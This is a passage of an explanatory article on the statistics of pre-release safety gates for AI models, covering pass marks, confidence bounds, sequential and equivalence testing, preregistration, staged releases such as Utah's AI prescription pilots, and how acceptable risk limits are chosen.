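If the pass mark is at most 2 failures in 1,000 prompts, a model with a true failure rate of 0.5%, two and a half times the apparent limit, still passes about one time in eight. Allowing no failures cuts that chance to less than 1%, but it also stops nearly two thirds of models with a true rate of 0.1%. Testing ten times as many prompts with the same 0.2% mark makes it less likely both that a model above the limit passes and that a model below it is stopped, because the chance of passing then falls more steeply as the true failure rate rises past the mark.

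The developer therefore has to choose two points on the curve, a failure rate at which the gate should almost always block the release and a lower one at which it should almost always let the release through. These two rates and the acceptable chances of error determine how many prompts to run and how many failures to allow. A developer that announces only a pass mark of "0.2%" has not specified most of these values.

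### Safety margins and a middle zone

Even with 10,000 prompts, a model whose true rate is exactly at the 0.2% limit passes more than half the time. If 0.2% is the most the committee can accept, the pass mark has to be lower. A simple way to ensure this is to require the upper confidence bound, rather than the measured rate, to be below the limit.

| Prompts tested | Most failures allowed if the 95% upper bound must be below 0.2% | Highest measured rate that passes |
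|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | No result can pass | None |
| 10,000 | 12 | 0.12% |
| 50,000 | 83 | 0.17% |

The margin shrinks as the test grows, so a developer that wants a borderline model to pass has a reason to test more. If the gate used the measured rate without a margin, a model over the limit would be more likely to pass a small test than a large one.

The confidence bound accounts only for chance, so the developer needs a further margin for missed failures and for requests that are harder than the test prompts. For example, if real requests might be up to three times as likely as test prompts to cause a failure, a 0.2% limit on failures in use requires a limit of about 0.07% on the test.

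Koessler and colleagues recommend larger margins for more serious and irreversible harms. They give an example from the Dutch nuclear industry, where an accident that kills ten people may have a yearly probability of at most 1 in 100,000, and one that kills 1,000 people at most 1 in a billion. The limit is 10,000 times lower for 100 times as many deaths, which reflects a particular aversion to large accidents.

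Many results will justify neither releasing a model nor blocking it, so a developer can set a middle range that leads to more testing. In the example with failure rates of 1% and 0.5%, the developer could start with even odds that the model is unsafe and update them after every prompt. It would release the model if the odds fell to 1 to 100, block it if they rose to 20 to 1, and otherwise keep testing with fresh prompts. An unsafe model would then have at most a 1% chance of being released, and a safe one at most a 5% chance of being blocked, however long the test goes on. Testing the safe model would take nearly 3,000 prompts on average.

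The error rates here already account for the extra testing. By contrast, extending a fixed test because the result was disappointing gives a bad model an extra chance to pass.

A middle zone can also apply to the risk itself. Koessler and colleagues describe how many industries set two risk limits. Risk above the higher limit is unacceptable, and risk between the two must be made "as low as reasonably practicable", which usually means reducing it until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. Critics find this standard vague, and some think it makes people too cautious. For AI, Koessler and colleagues suggest that crossing a limit could trigger deeper tests, perhaps with outside testers, or require the company to notify its board or a regulator with the power to veto the release. These steps seem easier to enforce than the "reasonably practicable" standard, because an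 outsider can check whether the company took them.

### When a model has to pass many gates

False alarms add up across gates just as errors add up across confidence bounds. If a safe model has to pass 20 independent gates, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, at least one will stop it 64% of the time. To bring this down to 5%, each gate would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.26%. The easiest way to do that is to make each gate more lenient, but then a dangerous model is more likely to pass. If a model is over the limit only on biological weapons, the biological weapons gate has to catch it, because the other 19 offer little protection.

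Researchers who test many hypotheses at once often demand stronger evidence for each result, to avoid reporting effects that aren't real. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that strict corrections of this kind can hide real risks in studies of whether a model helps people do harm, and that researchers should report both the corrected and uncorrected results.

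A developer can reduce false alarms without relaxing the gates by using more prompts. A gate needs roughly 3,100 prompts to distinguish a 1% failure rate from a 0.5% one with a 5% chance each of a false alarm and a false pass. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.26% while keeping the false-pass rate at 5% takes about 5,200 prompts.

Another option is to allow one retest on fresh prompts after a failure. A sound model would then have to fail both tests to be stopped, so its chance of being stopped by at least one of the 20 gates falls from 64% to about 5%. But a model over the limit also gets a second chance to pass, so its false-pass rate rises from 5% to 9.75%. A larger and stricter retest would reduce this problem.

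Separate limits can also add up to more risk than anyone intended. American regulators used to set a separate risk limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers of a rocket launch: explosive debris, toxic release and blast. Koessler and colleagues describe how the regulators later replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three together, close to the sum of the old limits. A developer that adds a new category of harm should likewise check whether the total risk is still acceptable. Otherwise, it could keep permitting more risk by dividing harms into smaller groups.

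### Showing that a difference is small enough

Some gates depend on trials with people to find out whether a model makes them more dangerous. Testers can give one group the model and another only ordinary tools, such as a search engine. Vaccaro and colleagues measure the model's "uplift" as the first group's performance divided by the second's, so a ratio of 1 means the model made no difference.

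Suppose 10 of 50 people succeed at a task without the model and 14 of 50 succeed with it. The difference is not statistically significant, but the true gain could plausibly be as high as 22 percentage points. If the developer had decided beforehand that a gain of 10 points would be too much, it could not clear the model based on this trial.

For this reason, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence testing, in which researchers assume the effect is too large unless the data rule that out. The usual method runs one test against a large increase and another against a large decrease, although for a release gate, the test against an increase matters most.

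The change reverses the developer's incentive. A small, noisy trial helps the developer if "no significant difference" is enough to pass, but the model will usually fail an equivalence test based on the same trial. A good trial can be expensive, though. If 20% of people succeed without help and the model adds nothing, a trial needs about 350 people per group for a 95% chance of ruling out a 10-point gain.

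Vaccaro and colleagues set the same 95% target for detecting the smallest uplift that would be a safety concern, because they consider a missed danger worse than a false alarm. They give the example of a ratio of 5, meaning that people score five times as high with the model as without it. The tasks have to be hard enough for that ratio to be possible. In Anthropic's weapons-planning trial with Claude Opus 4, people without the model scored 25%, so even a perfect score with it would have given a ratio of only 4. If people can do the task only with the model, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign of a new capability that calls for the highest scrutiny.

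Unless a developer records its plan before testing, it can choose a convenient limit after seeing the results. Kaur recommends that developers preregister the categories of harm, the failure rates they want to detect, how they will choose prompts and how the results will affect the decision. If the gate has a middle zone between pass and fail, the plan should also say how much retesting is allowed and what happens if the evidence is still inconclusive afterward.

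Publishing the whole plan could reveal dangerous methods and help a developer train its model for the test. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that national AI safety institutes keep such plans in restricted archives and have independent experts review the methods before any data collection. The review matters as much as the archive, because a plan recorded in advance can still specify a test that is too small.

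Preregistration helps only if outsiders can compare the plan with the results. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from frontier developers, Kaur found only one result for a yes-or-no harm that included exact counts of both failures and trials. Outsiders need both counts to calculate an upper bound on the failure rate.

### Releasing a system in stages

A staged release has a series of gates, and passing each one lets more people use the system. In October 2026, Utah began a pilot of a Nolla Health app that prescribes acne treatments to adults without an office visit. According to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), two physicians independently review every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. From then until the 500th patient, the app prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards.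 In the last stage, physicians review a 10% sample each month, plus every case involving a side effect or an escalation.

To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with the physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. By the rule of three, if 100 patients have no serious adverse events, the upper bound on the rate is about 3%, and if 500 have none, it is about 0.6%. But the physicians would probably have stopped the worst prescriptions in the first 100 cases, so only the other 400 patients show how safe the app is without that protection. For those 400 alone, the bound is about 0.75%.

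The app can meet the agreement target even if physicians disagree with five of its first 100 prescriptions, and the true disagreement rate could then be as high as 10%. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports the company's claim that clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of the app's recommendations. If the true disagreement rate is 4%, the app has about a 79% chance of meeting the target in the first stage, compared with about 18% if the rate is 8%.

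These limits are loose, but the possible harm is fairly small because the app can only choose from preapproved topical treatments and does not cover severe acne. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also forbids the company to use its terms of service to escape liability for physical or medical harm from the app's output. This gives the company a financial reason to care about a false pass.

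Physicians check more patients at each stage of an earlier Utah pilot, in which Doctronic's AI system renews existing prescriptions. They check the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. The system covers 192 drugs for conditions such as diabetes and depression, where a mistake could do more harm than one in acne treatment. In the first five months, physicians agreed with 91% of its recommendations to renew, Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports. That rate would have missed the acne pilot's 95% target, although the tasks are different and the sample was small.

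Staged release has a big advantage over a benchmark because the evidence comes from real use. It also limits the damage from a false pass. If n cases pass without a failure and the next stage has five times as many, the expected number of failures in it is at most about

3/n × 5n = 15

The answer is the same whether n is 100 or a million. A developer can therefore choose how fast to expand by deciding how many failures it could tolerate at each stage. If it could tolerate three, the next stage should be no larger than all the earlier stages combined.

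This method is unsuitable when even one failure would be intolerable, such as giving someone usable help in making a pandemic pathogen. A small trial would also be unlikely to include anyone trying to make such a weapon, and a real attacker could wait for the full release, so a trial with no failures would provide almost no evidence about this danger.

A developer also needs strong evidence of safety before the first stage of a release if the harm would appear too late or nobody could undo the release. Developing a biological weapon can take years, while a stage might last only a few weeks. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, it can't recall the copies after a bad result. In these cases, the developer can still expand access gradually as an extra precaution, starting with a few vetted users, but it should not count their clean record as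 proof that the model is safe for everyone.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

All these rules need a limit, and Koessler and colleagues found three main ways to choose one. Regulators can base it on the risks people already accept, such as those of driving. They can also copy the limits of other industries or compare costs and benefits directly.

The most common method is to copy a limit from another industry, but these limits vary widely. Many regulators accept a yearly risk of one in a million that a given person dies. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, however, the acceptable yearly probability ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. A company could therefore find precedent for a limit 100,000 times as lenient as another.

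Weighing risks directly against benefits is more principled but harder. Maritime regulators used aviation to work out how much benefit should justify the risk of one death, estimating the benefits from airlines' revenue. Koessler and colleagues doubt this would work for AI, since much of the value of a scientific discovery may never appear in a company's revenue.

Critics can reasonably object that the acceptable level of risk is a political choice, and that nobody should use a formula to present it as a technical one. The people who could die in an attack may not be the ones who benefit from the model, and nobody asked for their consent. Someone who thinks about risk in terms of rights may reject a limit that looks sensible when harms and benefits are added up. Existing limits already reflect such concerns. For example, American oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits for places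 such as schools, hospitals and prisons.

The loss ratio, meaning how many times worse a false pass is than a delay, is a political choice. Suppose the evidence leaves a 5% chance that a model is unsafe. A company that considers a false pass 10 times as bad as a delay would release the model, while a regulator that considers it 100 times as bad would not, even if they agreed on every test result. The company is likely to choose the lower ratio because it bears all the losses from a delay but only part of the harm from a disaster.

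Koessler and colleagues accept that these choices are difficult, but note that companies already make them implicitly whenever they release a model. They conclude that regulators should ideally set the limits, because regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives. The Frontier Model Forum also says that many parties should discuss how to set risk thresholds. It describes a newer alternative, the outcome-based threshold, where a developer names intolerable outcomes and tests whether its model could "uniquely enable" a way of causing them. This avoids estimating a probability, but a model that made an already possible attack much easier might not cross the threshold.

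Whoever sets the limit must also decide what to compare the model with. Koessler and colleagues warn that if each company counts only the risk it adds to what its competitors are expected to release, every company could behave recklessly because it expects the others to. A fixed limit on total risk would prevent this, but no company can keep to such a limit alone.

Giving the decision to a public body does not end the disagreement. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the prescription-renewal pilot. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) addressed their objections, and the pilot continued. The state had the legal authority to accept the risk, and the dispute was at least between public officials, over a written agreement that anyone could read.
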